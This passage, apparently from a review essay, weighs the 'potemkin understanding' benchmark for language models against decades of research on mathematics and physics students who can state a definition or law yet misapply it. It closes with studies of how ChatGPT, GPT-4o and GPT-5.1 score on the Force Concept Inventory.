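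A strict grading standard might also explain why DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on the automated test, at 25% against 19%, even though it contradicted its own examples less often. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, also did worse than GPT-4o, at 33% each against 23%. Reasoning models may write harder questions or find more to object to in an answer. They may also understand the concepts less well, though that would be hard to reconcile with their low rates of contradiction. The models often disagreed with their own work, but the scores alone cannot separate these explanations or establish how often the models misunderstood a concept.

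### Nobody gave the tasks to people

Mancoridis and colleagues' only evidence that people would not also fail these tasks is an appendix of examples, which they selected to illustrate mistakes that people typically would not make. Examples selected this way can show that strange errors exist, but we can't use them to estimate what share of the errors are strange or how often people would fail the other tasks.

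Some of the examples are convincing. A Mistral model outside the benchmark gave "glow" and "leather" when asked for a slant rhyme. GPT-4o had to complete the five-syllable first line of a haiku and put "Old" before "man", which makes only two syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues also report that GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality, that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, and then gave 4 as a possible side for a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2. A person who had just stated the rule could make that mistake in a hurry, but would probably see it when asked to check.

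Other examples are less convincing. In the conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues, a model had to complete "Further ___" to make an anapest, a group of three syllables with the stress on the last, and it answered "than before". "Further" starts with a stressed syllable, so no ending could make the whole phrase an anapest. "Than before" is an anapest on its own, and a person who knew the concept might well have given the same answer.

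In another example, a model had to add a line showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. It wrote that the speaker felt all eyes were on them while knowing that they probably weren't. Strictly speaking, someone who knows this isn't overestimating how much others notice them. But many people who can define the effect would probably write something similar.

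The online critic who halved the columns makes a better point about keystones, which is that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding the subject. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in people than the framework assumes. The study also provides no way to prove that any particular set of questions is a keystone. The critic wanted a human baseline, and guessed that people's failure rate would probably be below 20% to 30%. That may be right for rhymes and haikus, but I would not be surprised by a much higher rate for a three-by-three game with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes. Research on mathematics students also suggests caution about definitions in general.

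Mancoridis and colleagues address part of this objection. They accept that a definition alone may not be enough to show understanding, since a teacher might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. So they simulated stricter tests, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. They counted a model that passed as understanding the concept if it also answered ten further classification questions correctly. The rate of understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples added, which they call a modest gain.

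Whether 0.40 is low depends on how people would do. If understanding requires getting all ten answers right, as the description suggests, the standard is harsh. Someone with an independent 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. At 85%, the figure is about 20%. The simulation shows that passing a longer test did not guarantee success for these models, but it does not show that it would for people.

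No one seems to have rerun the benchmark on 2026 models or published human scores on its tasks. Its rates therefore describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer systems have overtaken. The nearest recent evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify a character's state of mind with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% at identifying states of mind and 27.5% at using them, and the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the models tested.

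On OpenToM, another benchmark of the same ability, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, DynToM, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. These models had to infer a character's mental state in a particular story, not define a concept, so the results don't update the potemkin rates. They do show that large gaps still appeared in October 2026 and that their size depended heavily on the test. The researchers also closed part of the gap with interventions such as putting worked examples in the prompt. Nobody has reported trying such interventions on the potemkin benchmark, where they could help separate models that lack a concept from models that have it but don't use it.

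## Mathematics students who state a definition and do not use it

Mathematics is a good subject for testing Mancoridis and colleagues' assumption that people who can define a concept also understand it. A formal definition settles every case, so the correct answers don't depend on graders' opinions. For more than forty years, researchers have collected examples of students who know a definition but don't use it.

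### Concept image and concept definition

*Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (Tall and Vinner, 1981) introduced two terms that the field still uses. A concept definition is a form of words that specifies a concept. A concept image is everything a person associates with the concept, including mental pictures, properties and procedures. For example, a child who has only subtracted positive whole numbers may notice that subtracting always gives a smaller number. This observation becomes part of the child's concept image of subtraction and will cause trouble when the child meets negative numbers.

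People use only part of a concept image at a time, and different questions may bring up parts that conflict. According to Tall and Vinner, a person feels the conflict only when both parts come to mind together. They mention students who often denied that √2 was a complex number, though several of them had defined real numbers, which include √2, as complex numbers with imaginary part zero. These students gave a correct definition and then a wrong classification, much like GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme.

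Tall and Vinner give no count for √2, but they do for a similar conflict. They asked 36 students arriving at an English university for the limit of 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + …, the number the running total closes in on. They also asked whether 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1 or is just less. Fourteen students answered that the sum has the limit 2 but that 0.999… is less than 1. These answers contradict each other, because the sum is 1 + 0.999…. In a later test, the same students had to write some decimals as fractions, and 13 of the 14 then equated 0.999… with 1. One student wrote "rubbish" after working out that 0.999… must be three times 0.333…, and therefore three times a third.

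People also give conflicting answers about one concept when asked about it in separate questions. The conflict is milder than GPT-4o's, because a student has to relate the sum to the decimal to see it, and because some students may have changed their minds between the tests. The student who wrote "rubbish" noticed the problem once both facts were on the same page.

Limits of functions were harder still. Formally, f(x) has the limit c as x approaches a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − c| < ε whenever 0 < |x − a| < δ. In words, f(x) stays as close to c as you like, provided x is close enough to a without being equal to it. Tall and Vinner asked 70 first-year students with high grades in school mathematics to define such a limit and to explain an example. Only four gave a correct formal definition, and three of them used it in the example. The fourth relied on the informal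 idea of f(x) "approaching" c, which also works there. The few students who could state the formal definition showed hardly any gap, though four people are far too few to estimate a rate.

Two years later, during a lecture, Tall and Vinner asked 22 of these students a question without warning. Suppose that f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and that g(y) approaches c as y approaches b. Must g(f(x)) approach c as x approaches a? Twenty-one said yes and refused to change their answer when pressed. The correct answer is no. For example, let f(x) always be 0, and let g(y) be 0 everywhere except at y = 0, where it is 1. Then g(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0, because the definition of a limit ignores the value at the point itself, yet g(f(x)) is always 1. The picture of one quantity getting closer and closer to another leaves out the case where the two are already equal.

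These students had worked with the formal definition for two years, but Tall and Vinner did not ask them to state it that day, and some might have been unable to. Most mathematicians would sympathise, since the statement is true for nearly every pair of functions a student meets.

### Functions without formulas

A function assigns to each element of one set exactly one element of another. The definition doesn't require a formula or a graph without gaps, but teachers often state it once and then spend months on examples that all have formulas. Tall and Vinner warned that students taught this way might learn to recite the definition while thinking of functions as formulas.

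Stevens's *Concept Image* summarises a 1989 study in which Vinner and his colleague Dreyfus looked for such students. They gave a questionnaire to 271 first-year college students at two Israeli institutions and to 36 junior high school teachers who had not majored in mathematics. Respondents judged whether particular examples were functions and whether functions with certain properties could exist. One question was about a function that takes a whole-number value at every x except the whole numbers, where its value is not whole. Such a function is easy to construct from the definition by setting it to ½ at every whole number and 0 everywhere else, but someone looking for a neat formula may conclude that it doesn't exist.

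Vinner and Dreyfus sorted people's definitions of a function into seven categories and compared them with the same people's answers. Some respondents gave the formal definition and then rejected examples because the graph had a break or because the function changed its character partway along. Vinner and Dreyfus called this compartmentalization, meaning a person keeps two potentially conflicting ideas of a concept and uses them for different tasks. Stevens reports that compartmentalization was less common among students taking more advanced mathematics.

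They counted the people who gave the formal definition but did not use it on the other questions. This is close to, but not the same as, a conditional failure rate, because someone can ignore a definition and still answer correctly. For instance, a person who thinks of functions as formulas will correctly say that y = x² is a function.

In *Different views*, Viirman, Attorps and Tossavainen (2010) gave a similar questionnaire to 34 engineering and teacher students at a Swedish university. Only three defined a function as a correspondence or dependence that gives exactly one value each time. Ten described some kind of machine that turns inputs into outputs, and nine described a rule or formula. The other 12 gave no useful definition. If we counted only the formal definition as correct, the conditional failure rate for this class would be based on only three students.

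Some of the Swedish students may have been following their textbook, since the one used by the engineers defined a function as a rule. Their answers also resembled the earliest definitions of a function, from the eighteenth century, which required an algebraic expression. Shared mistakes like these support the assumption of Mancoridis and colleagues that human misunderstandings have structure, since people do not seem to invent their own ideas of functions at random.

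### Ignoring a definition in plain view

Interviews can show what a student does with a definition, which a questionnaire often can't. Edwards and Ward (2004), in *Surprises from Mathematics Education Research*, describe a student they call Stephanie, who was taking real analysis, the rigorous study of limits and related ideas. Her course defined an infinite decimal as the smallest number at least as large as all of its shortened versions. For 0.999…, these are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so by this definition 0.999… equals 1.

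Stephanie could explain this definition and used it correctly to show that 0.333… is one third. Then, with the definition still in front of her, she argued that 0.999… is not 1. Her reason was that dividing 1 by 3 gives 0.333…, but dividing 1 by 1 does not give 0.999….

The student would have passed even a stricter test, like those in the potemkin study, that asked for the definition and one correct application. She then misapplied the concept, though she could at least give a reason for her mistake. Most people first meet recurring decimals through long division.

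Jesse, another student in the same study, gave an acceptable definition of continuity but claimed that the absolute value function, which turns negative numbers positive, is not continuous at 0. He kept saying that according to the definition it should be, but he remembered from an earlier course that there was something "different" about this function. Its graph does have a corner at 0, so it has no single slope there, but a corner is not a break. Jesse saw that the definition applied and used it correctly, but he trusted his memory over the result.

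Ward, a mathematician, suspected that the trouble came from words such as "limit" and "continuous", which also have everyday meanings. He bet Edwards that students would have less trouble, or at least different trouble, with the unfamiliar terms of abstract algebra. They interviewed eight of the 14 students in Ward's own course, twice each for an hour, with written definitions available throughout. The students had similar trouble, and Ward lost the bet.

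One task involved cosets, which are sets formed by combining one element of a larger structure with every element of a smaller structure inside it. Heidi, a student who had already calculated cosets in class, tried for more than twenty minutes to calculate some without success. When Edwards asked why the definition in front of her wasn't helping, she answered, "Because I know how to do it, because I did it". She doesn't seem to have read the definition until Edwards pointedly told her to.

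The students then met a new definition for multiplying cosets. Heidi and another student, Andre, treated it like expanding a pair of brackets in school algebra. A third, Blake, wondered for a while whether it was a strange way to describe merging the two sets. Blake understood well what mathematical definitions are for, and he kept returning to this one for an answer. His confusion looks more like ordinary difficulty with a new idea than a knowing–doing gap.

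Edwards and Ward suggest that some students misunderstand what a mathematical definition is. A mathematical definition sets what a word will mean, whereas a dictionary definition describes how people already use a word and so can be slightly wrong. Stephanie thought that a mathematician's colleagues would have to check a new definition for errors, and she seems to have concluded that the one in her course was not quite right for 0.999…. If so, she knew the definition but did not accept that it determines what 0.999… means.

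We can't estimate how common such failures are from these interviews. Edwards and Ward chose definitions and tasks they expected to be difficult and to conflict with students' existing ideas, and they describe only a few students in detail.

They also cite a case with a much easier concept. A teacher named Prevost taught summer geometry to high school students who had failed it the year before. Almost all of them could recite the definitions, but in practice they counted a figure as a given shape if it "looks like" one. When they saw a square whose sides were not parallel to the edges of the page, they called it "a diamond, perhaps, but not a square". A square is no harder to define than a haiku. Because these students had failed the course, they would be a poor sample of people in general.

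Asghari (2026), in *Surprises from mathematics education research*, a review of Edwards and Ward's paper, objects to treating the concept image as an obstacle. Mathematicians rely on images too. They answer "a quarter" when asked what fraction of a circle is shaded, although a circle is strictly only the curve and has no inside to shade. When they are asked how many times a line crosses the circle, they use the strict meaning and answer "two". He thinks students need to learn when to follow the image and when to follow the definition. This is a good reason to count only wrong answers, rather than every answer that ignores a definition.

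### Six students for every professor

People who are good at mathematics can also make mistakes with much simpler material. In a 1981 study, Clement, Lochhead and Monk gave 150 calculus-level students a problem that Thomas (1994) quotes. The students had to write an equation showing that a university has six times as many students as professors, using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. The correct equation is S = 6P, and the typical mistake is to write 6S = P.

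Anyone who tried the reversed equation, 6S = P, on a university with 60 students and 10 professors would get 360 = 10. Lopez-Real (1995) describes Clement's explanation that people picture six students beside one professor and write down the picture, using S as a label for students instead of the number of students.

But treating letters as labels for objects can't be the whole explanation. Lopez-Real notes that students still reverse the equation for statements like "y is 8 times z", where the letters don't stand for any objects. Copying the words in order can't explain that case either, because it would give the correct equation, y = 8z.

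This is only half of a test for a knowing–doing gap, because students were not asked to explain what "six times as many" means or what a letter in an equation stands for. Students taking calculus could presumably do both, but that needs checking. The problem is still useful because it shows that we can't excuse every human misapplication by saying the idea was new or difficult.

### A definition test with 187 students

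Alcock and Simpson (2009), in *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification*, came closer to measuring how often people misapply a definition. They tested 187 first-term mathematics students at a high-ranking British university that required the top grade in both school mathematics qualifications. They chose two simple concepts to avoid the complicated logic of limits. A sequence is increasing if every term is at least as large as the one before, and decreasing if every term is at most as large as the one before. By these definitions, a constant sequence is both, and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is neither.

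The students first classified ten sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither, using their own understanding of the words. They then saw the definitions, heard a short explanation and classified the same sequences again. The table gives the six sequences that caused the most trouble and the share of students whose answer for each agreed with the definitions.

| Sequence | Correct answer | Before | After |
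|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | neither | 50% | 71% |
| 1, −1, 2, −2, … | neither | 12% | 65% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, … | both | 0% | 46% |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, … | neither | 6% | 65% |
| 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, … | increasing | 87% | 76% |
| 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, … | neither | 11% | 68% |

The definitions helped a lot, but only 54 students (29%) classified all ten sequences correctly after seeing them. Students classified the sequence 6, 6, 7, 7, … less accurately than before. Some may have read "at least as large" as "larger".

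Their mistakes also had a pattern. With four possible answers for each of ten sequences, students could complete the test in more than a million ways, yet about three-quarters of them gave one of just seven combinations of answers. Several of the wrong combinations would make sense if students had misread "every". For example, each step in 0, 1, 0, 1, … goes either up or down, so a student might decide that the sequence is both increasing and decreasing. This is some of the better evidence that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, although a quarter of the students gave combinations that at most two others shared.

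But a short test can miss a misunderstanding even when there are only a few to detect. Thirty students got everything right except the constant sequence. If Alcock and Simpson had left that sequence out, these students would have seemed to understand both concepts. A keystone for "increasing" and "decreasing" would need to include a constant sequence, and the researchers had to test people to learn how many would get it wrong. Asking students to recite the definition could hardly replace that question, since all 30 had just read the definition and still got the constant sequence wrong.

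Across all ten sequences, the students got about 21% of the questions wrong after seeing the definitions. This error rate isn't comparable with the models' rate on the potemkin classification task, because guessing gives a 75% error rate on the students' four-way questions and only 50% on the models' yes-or-no questions. The students had also met the definitions only minutes earlier, whereas the models had probably seen theirs many times in training.

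The choice of examples matters even more. The students' error rate was 35% on the six sequences in the table and about 1% on the other four, which included easy ones such as 1, 4, 9, 16, …. The same students could have had almost any overall error rate between those two, depending on the mix of sequences.

The potemkin benchmark has no mathematical definitions like these, but a model could take Alcock and Simpson's test unchanged. To measure a knowing–doing gap, though, researchers would also have to ask the model and the students to state the definitions from memory, which Alcock and Simpson did not do.

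## Physics students who know Newton's laws and answer against them

Most mathematics students first meet a concept such as continuity in class, but physics students have been pushing, throwing and dropping things since infancy. By the time they hear of Newton's laws, they already have beliefs about what makes things move, many of them wrong. Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *Common sense concepts about motion*, interviewed 22 students taking physics at Arizona State University. Most could state Newton's laws on request but usually couldn't see how the laws applied to a particular question. One student knew that a thrown object follows a parabola, but added, "I never understood why."

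### A test made from students' mistakes

The 22 students had already taken a multiple-choice test. Halloun and Hestenes developed it over three years with more than 1,000 students (*The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, 1985). Students wrote out their own answers to early versions, and the most common mistakes became the wrong options, or distractors, in the final test. Tests of basic concepts made in this way are called concept inventories.

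Hestenes and two high-school teachers revised this test into the one physics teachers now use most, the *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992). They kept about half of the old questions. The first version had 29 questions and the current one has 30, each with five options. The questions describe everyday events in ordinary language and require no calculation. According to the paper, most physics professors think the questions are too trivial to be informative until they see their own students' scores.

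A student who guesses at random will score about 20%. A student with firm misconceptions can score even lower, because the wrong options include the answers that student would give.

Hestenes and his co-authors list 28 misconceptions that the distractors can reveal. One is that motion implies force, so a moving object must have something pushing it in the direction it moves. A closely related one is impetus, the idea that a push stays inside a thrown object and keeps it moving until the push runs out. A third, the dominance principle, leads to the usual answer about Mazur's truck and car. Students tend to see a collision as a fight, so they expect the bigger or more active object to exert the larger force, and this belief is among the last they give up.

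### A stone on the ice

Suppose a curler releases a 20-kilogram stone at 2 metres per second, and it slides to a halt. According to Newton's laws, her push ended when her hand left the stone. The ice's upward force cancels the stone's weight, which leaves only friction, say 2 newtons, pointing backwards. Without friction, the stone would never stop. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the stone slows by 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 metres per second every second and stops after 20 seconds.

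Someone who believes in impetus would say the push goes into the stone, carries it forward, and gradually fades until none is left and the stone stops. Some students in the Arizona interviews thought impetus lasts until something resists it, but most thought it starts to wear out at once. If they were right, the stone would eventually stop even on perfectly smooth ice.

Both accounts fit what people see at an ice rink, where there is always some friction. A student can calculate the 20 seconds correctly while believing that a forward force remains in the stone, because the formula uses only the friction and the mass. Asking which forces act on the stone would reveal this mistake, which marking only the number would miss.

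The philosopher Jean Buridan gave impetus theory its standard form in the fourteenth century, and Halloun and Hestenes point out that leading thinkers before Newton seriously defended every misconception about motion common among students today.

In a study published in 1982 by the education researcher John Clement, students drew the forces on a tossed coin while it was still rising. Apart from air resistance, the only force on the coin is gravity, which pulls it down. Even after a mechanics course, about 75% of the students also drew an upward arrow. In interviews, students called this upward force things like "the force of the throw".

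That figure may be out of date. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, gave a slightly modified version of the coin question to 644 students who had already studied forces, and consistently fewer of them drew the upward arrow. The results for a pendulum question were similar. In the original study, 63% of students drew a force in the direction of the swing, while in the 2022 study only 14.5% drew any sideways force, ranging from under 5% to 37% across groups.

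Robertson and her colleagues don't know why their results differ so much from the earlier ones. Better teaching is one possibility, since all of their courses drew on research into how students learn physics. Their sample also probably overrepresented wealthy students.

### How much a course changes

Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared physics courses by their normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class actually achieves:

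normalized gain = (average after − average before) ÷ (100 − average before)

Students in one course at Arizona State averaged 52% before teaching and 63% afterwards. They gained 11 of a possible 48 points, a normalized gain of about 0.23. Regular high-school classes in Arizona went from 27% to 48%, almost twice as many points. But they had more room to improve, so their normalized gain was only a little higher, at 21 ÷ 73, or about 0.29.

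Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. In the 14 traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, and the average normalized gain was 0.23. In the other 48, students discussed questions and got immediate feedback, and the average was 0.48. No course reached 0.7. Hake had asked teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledges that those with poor results were less likely to respond. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that how students learn Newton's laws has a big effect on whether they use them.

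Scores also vary widely between groups of students. Persson (2018), in *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, reports that physics majors at a Norwegian university averaged 78% before their course and 86% after it, which was too high for the test to distinguish well between them. Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues (2021), in *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, tested 353 students in six courses at the University of Johannesburg, and class averages ranged from 28% to 38%.

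The Johannesburg researchers focused on questions in which one wrong option is almost right but includes a false detail, such as an extra force in the direction of motion. On one of these questions, a third-semester class chose that option exactly as often as the right one.

### Testing both halves of the gap

No question on the inventory requires students to state a law, so researchers who want to measure a knowing–doing gap have to test both whether students can state a law and whether they apply it.

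Hestenes (1998), in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, reports that nearly 80% of the students in a typical university physics course could state Newton's third law at the start. At the end, judging by their inventory answers, less than 15% fully understood it. In a class of 100, about 80 could state the law and at most 15 fully understood it. Even if all 15 were among the 80, the other 65 had a knowing–doing gap, so the conditional failure rate was at least 65 ÷ 80, or about 81%.

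This is a rough estimate. Hestenes mentions the figures in passing, while defending his own test, and gives neither the number of students nor a definition of full understanding. If a student had to get every question about the third law right, a single slip counted as a failure. The potemkin study counted each answer separately, so its failure rates aren't comparable. But a figure as high as 81% makes it very doubtful that people who can state a law can generally use it.

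Mazur was shocked by his own students' inventory scores. According to Hestenes, he interviewed more than 100 of them and confirmed that they had trouble with the concepts. He also began to put pairs of questions on the same topic in his exams. In one pair, about electric circuits, students first had to find currents and voltages, which they could calculate by a standard method, and then say what would happen to the brightness of some light bulbs when a switch closed. Physicists find the second question easier, but many students did well on the first and badly on the second.

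Mazur's pair of questions compares two ways of using the same physics. Neither question asks students to state a law, so the pair doesn't measure a knowing–doing gap as defined here. But it does rule out the excuse that the students had learned only a few sentences about circuits.

Students with good grades can have the same problem. Those who earned an A in physics at Arizona State, mainly by solving standard exam problems, averaged only about 75% on Halloun and Hestenes's original test after the course. More practice with such problems may not help much. Kim and Pak (2002) reached that conclusion in a Korean study titled *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*.

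Hestenes interviewed 16 students who were starting graduate mechanics and found that three still did not understand the third law. They applied the dominance principle to two vehicles, much as beginners do. When he questioned them step by step, all three found and corrected their mistakes. They seem to have had much of the knowledge they needed but to have missed the first of Ryle's two steps in applying a rule, which is recognizing that the rule covers the case.

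Hestenes and colleagues report a related gap from the same interviews. Archimedes' principle states that a fluid pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces. Only two of the 16 students really understood this upward force. About a third of the others could state the principle but did not know that the force exists because pressure increases with depth.

### One wrong theory or many fragments

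Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Researchers who study physics learning have argued for decades about whether students have a wrong theory of motion or no theory at all, which is a very similar issue.

The psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues showed students diagrams of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left each tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing is left to bend its path. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported in 1980 that 33% of the students drew a curved path when the tube was shaped like a C. Some explained that the tube gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off. McCloskey concluded that people develop a naive theory of motion much like medieval impetus theory.

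The same experiment provides some evidence against him. 51% of students drew a curved path for the spiral tube, and 30% did for a ball whirled on a string. If the same students answered all three questions, at least 18% of them drew a curve for the spiral tube and a straight line for the C-shaped one. Someone with a settled theory of curving momentum should have drawn a curve both times.

The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued that people's knowledge of physics comes in pieces, which would mean that students have no theory for a teacher to refute. Each piece is a small, general idea, such as that more effort produces more effect, and the situation determines which pieces come to mind. For example, a student might think that things keep doing what they have been doing when looking at a spiral, but not when looking at a gentle bend.

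The best test is to give students isomorphic questions, which require the same principle in different settings. Halloun and Hestenes checked how consistently 478 university students answered such questions before their course.

| Mistaken belief | Showed it at least once | Showed it consistently |
|---|---|---|
| With no net force, an object slows down | 47% | 1% |
| Under a constant force, an object moves at constant speed | 66% | 2% |
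| A moving object needs an impetus to keep it going | 65% | 40% |
| An object's path depends on the impetus it received | 37% | 3% |

Three of the four beliefs look like fragments, since hardly any students who showed them did so consistently. The exception is the belief that motion needs an impetus. About three-fifths of the students who ever showed it did so every time, as McCloskey would expect. After the course, 44% still showed this belief at least once, and 24% did so consistently.

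Correct answers were no more consistent. About two-thirds of the students picked the right path for a projectile, but only a fifth of them also picked the similar path of a rocket with its engines firing. In both cases, a constant force acts on a moving object and bends its path into a parabola. In interviews, students had great difficulty finding anything in common between the two cases.

In the interviews, students almost always gave the same answers as on the written test, and they usually had reasons, so random guessing can't explain these results. A person may therefore answer the same question the same way each time but be inconsistent across questions, whereas a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

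Some students' answers may also look inconsistent or fragmented to a physicist because the students are consistently applying a wrong theory that makes more distinctions than Newton's. One student thought that a ball thrown by hand would fly straight for longer than a ball released from an aeroplane at the same speed, explaining that the thrower gives the ball "power" while the plane merely carries it. The student gave different answers for the two balls because of this distinction, which Newton's laws do not make.

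Other students contradicted themselves more plainly. Halloun and Hestenes described two balls moving at steady speeds of 10 and 15 miles per hour and asked what speed they have when the faster one catches up with the slower. One student answered that both have the same speed, somewhere between 10 and 15. When reminded that the speeds never change, the student took this back, but then wondered how the balls could meet without having the same speed.

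This human example of incoherence is quite close to GPT-4o's trouble with its own rhyme. The student's answer conflicts with a fact in the question, and the student doesn't use two facts about speed to resolve the conflict. Unlike GPT-4o's answer, the student's has an obvious source, since over 30% of the students confused being in the same place with having the same speed.

### Do right answers belong together?

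Hestenes and his co-authors describe Newton's concept of force as having six parts, including each of the three laws and the rule for adding forces. If students learn each part as a unit, those who get one question about a part right should tend to get the other questions about that part right too.

Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?*, looked for such groups using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions on which the same people tend to do well. According to *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Wells, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), Huffman and Heller found only two groups of questions in the answers of 145 high-school students, one about the third law and one about kinds of force. In the answers of 750 university students, they found only the group about kinds of force. These results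 were a reason to doubt that a score on the inventory measures how well a student grasps a single, unified concept.

The test's designers defended it in the same journal later that year, and the critics replied that scores should be used with caution. Hestenes and his co-authors had already given part of a defence in the 1992 paper, where they held that only someone who thinks in Newton's terms gives consistently Newtonian answers. If so, we shouldn't expect a class of mostly beginners to show six neat groups. The critics also conceded, as Hake notes, that the inventory was among the most reliable and useful physics tests available.

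Later studies have found between five and nine groups, and Wells and colleagues suggest that Huffman and Heller's criterion for counting a group may have been too strict. But the number depends so much on the method that treating a total score as a measure of one ability would be unwise. To measure a knowing–doing gap, it makes more sense to pair a statement of one law with questions about that law, as Hestenes did with Newton's third.

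### How many misunderstandings are there?

If McCloskey is right, people misunderstand force in only a few ways, and a short test could detect them. A question about the forces on a curling stone would identify anyone who believed in impetus, and a few more questions would identify people who held the other mistaken theories. Such a test is the sort of keystone that Mancoridis and colleagues need.

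In diSessa's view, the pieces might be few, but people can combine them in many ways. Even with only the inventory's 28 misconceptions, each of which a student either has or lacks, there would be 2²⁸ possible combinations, or about 268 million. Real students surely don't use most of these. But a student who answers correctly in one setting may still answer incorrectly in the next, as most did with the rocket, so a keystone would have to cover a great many settings.

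Wells and colleagues found some evidence that the errors have structure. They looked for wrong answers that tended to occur together in more than 4,500 sets of answers from before a course and more than 4,700 from after one. They found nine groups before teaching and 11 after it. Most matched known misconceptions, though some appeared only because several questions shared the same introduction. They caution that these groups can't settle the argument between theories and fragments, because the inventory was not designed to test how a change of setting affects a student's reasoning.

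So researchers who have already tested other students can predict physics students' wrong answers to individual questions fairly well. It is much harder to predict one student's whole set of answers, as a keystone would have to do.

Right answers can also mislead, because Hestenes and colleagues found that students fairly often chose the Newtonian option for a non-Newtonian reason. This happened so often on one question about combining forces that the designers later dropped the question, which slightly lowered students' scores. They advise teachers against putting much weight on any single question, and they set the threshold for Newtonian thinking at about 80% of the whole test. The potemkin study, by contrast, used a single definition as its main keystone.

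## Language models on the physics tests written for students

Students and language models have taken many of the same concept inventories, sometimes with identical questions, so researchers can compare both which mistakes they make and how many. Researchers didn't ask models to state a law before using it in any of the studies below, so the results can't be used to calculate how often models fail to apply a law they can state. But in several studies they asked models to explain their answers, and a model that cites the right law and then chooses a wrong answer shows the knowing–doing gap within a single response.

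### From 60% to 86%

Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, gave the Force Concept Inventory to ChatGPT in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT accepted only text, so he described the pictures in words. It got 18 of the 30 questions right, or 60%, which the test's designers treat as the point where a student is just starting to think in Newton's terms.

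Several of ChatGPT's mistakes are common among students. It assumed that a moving object given a new push moves in the direction of that push, regardless of its earlier motion, and returns to its earlier motion when the push ends. Kortemeyer links these errors to impetus. In an odder mistake, ChatGPT calculated that one block sped up from 1 to 3.5 metres per second while another moved at a steady 2, then concluded that they never had the same speed. A student who confuses being in the same place with having the same speed would have picked the moments when the blocks were level.

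Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, concluded that ChatGPT's responses were consistent with an accurate understanding of the theory but often misapplied it, much as students do. A fuller account by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, gives an average score of 51%. In one of its examples, a hockey puck sliding across the ice is kicked from the side, and ChatGPT simply added the two speeds. If the puck was moving at 3 metres per second and the kick alone would have given it 4, its new speed is 5, not 7, because the two motions are at right angles.

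ChatGPT's individual errors looked like students' errors, but its strengths were different. It scored 88% on questions about Newton's third law, which students find especially hard to accept, and only 19% on questions about the second. Each figure is based on only four questions.

West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, also tested GPT-3.5 but interpreted its mistakes differently. He found almost all of them random or self-contradictory, whereas a person's wrong answer often follows logically from a false premise. In one question, a ball swinging in a circle is moving north when its string breaks. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the ball would continue in a straight line along the tangent, but then gave this direction as east, and finally selected a path that started north and curved west.

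Physicists who tested the same model on the same inventory disagreed about whether its errors were humanlike. They judged the explanations informally, and none of them checked whether readers could tell ChatGPT's explanations from students' in a blind test.

GPT-4 got 28 of the 30 questions right in West's test in March 2023, and one of its two wrong answers would have been correct if air resistance mattered. Yet GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 69% when Reid and Galloway repeated an earlier test of it in *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*. The difference probably comes largely from the pictures. West had already interpreted them by describing them in words, while later researchers generally gave the models images of the questions. According to *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), 11 of the 30 questions can't be answered without the picture.

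In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots from 54 physics inventories in 35 languages. It averaged 71% in English and beat the published student average in 69% of the comparisons they could make. Across all languages, it got 81% of text-only questions right and 79% of those with unnecessary pictures, but only 49% of those that required the picture. Its scores on the Force Concept Inventory ranged from 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing, to 74% in Polish and Portuguese. The physics is the same in every language, so the low Punjabi score probably reflects trouble reading the questions.

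Deutsch and Oca's *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, on 20 questions from the inventory, 100 times each. The model got 76.25% right. It received the questions as screenshots and had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out its working. It answered 11 questions correctly every time and three incorrectly every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 runs.

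Deutsch and Oca also showed 38 engineering students a wrong GPT-5.1 solution to a mechanics question, and 36 of them rejected it. This is some evidence that most people with physics training would not make the same mistake. But the students knew that a model had written the solution, which may have made them suspicious. Twelve of them rejected a correct solution to another question.

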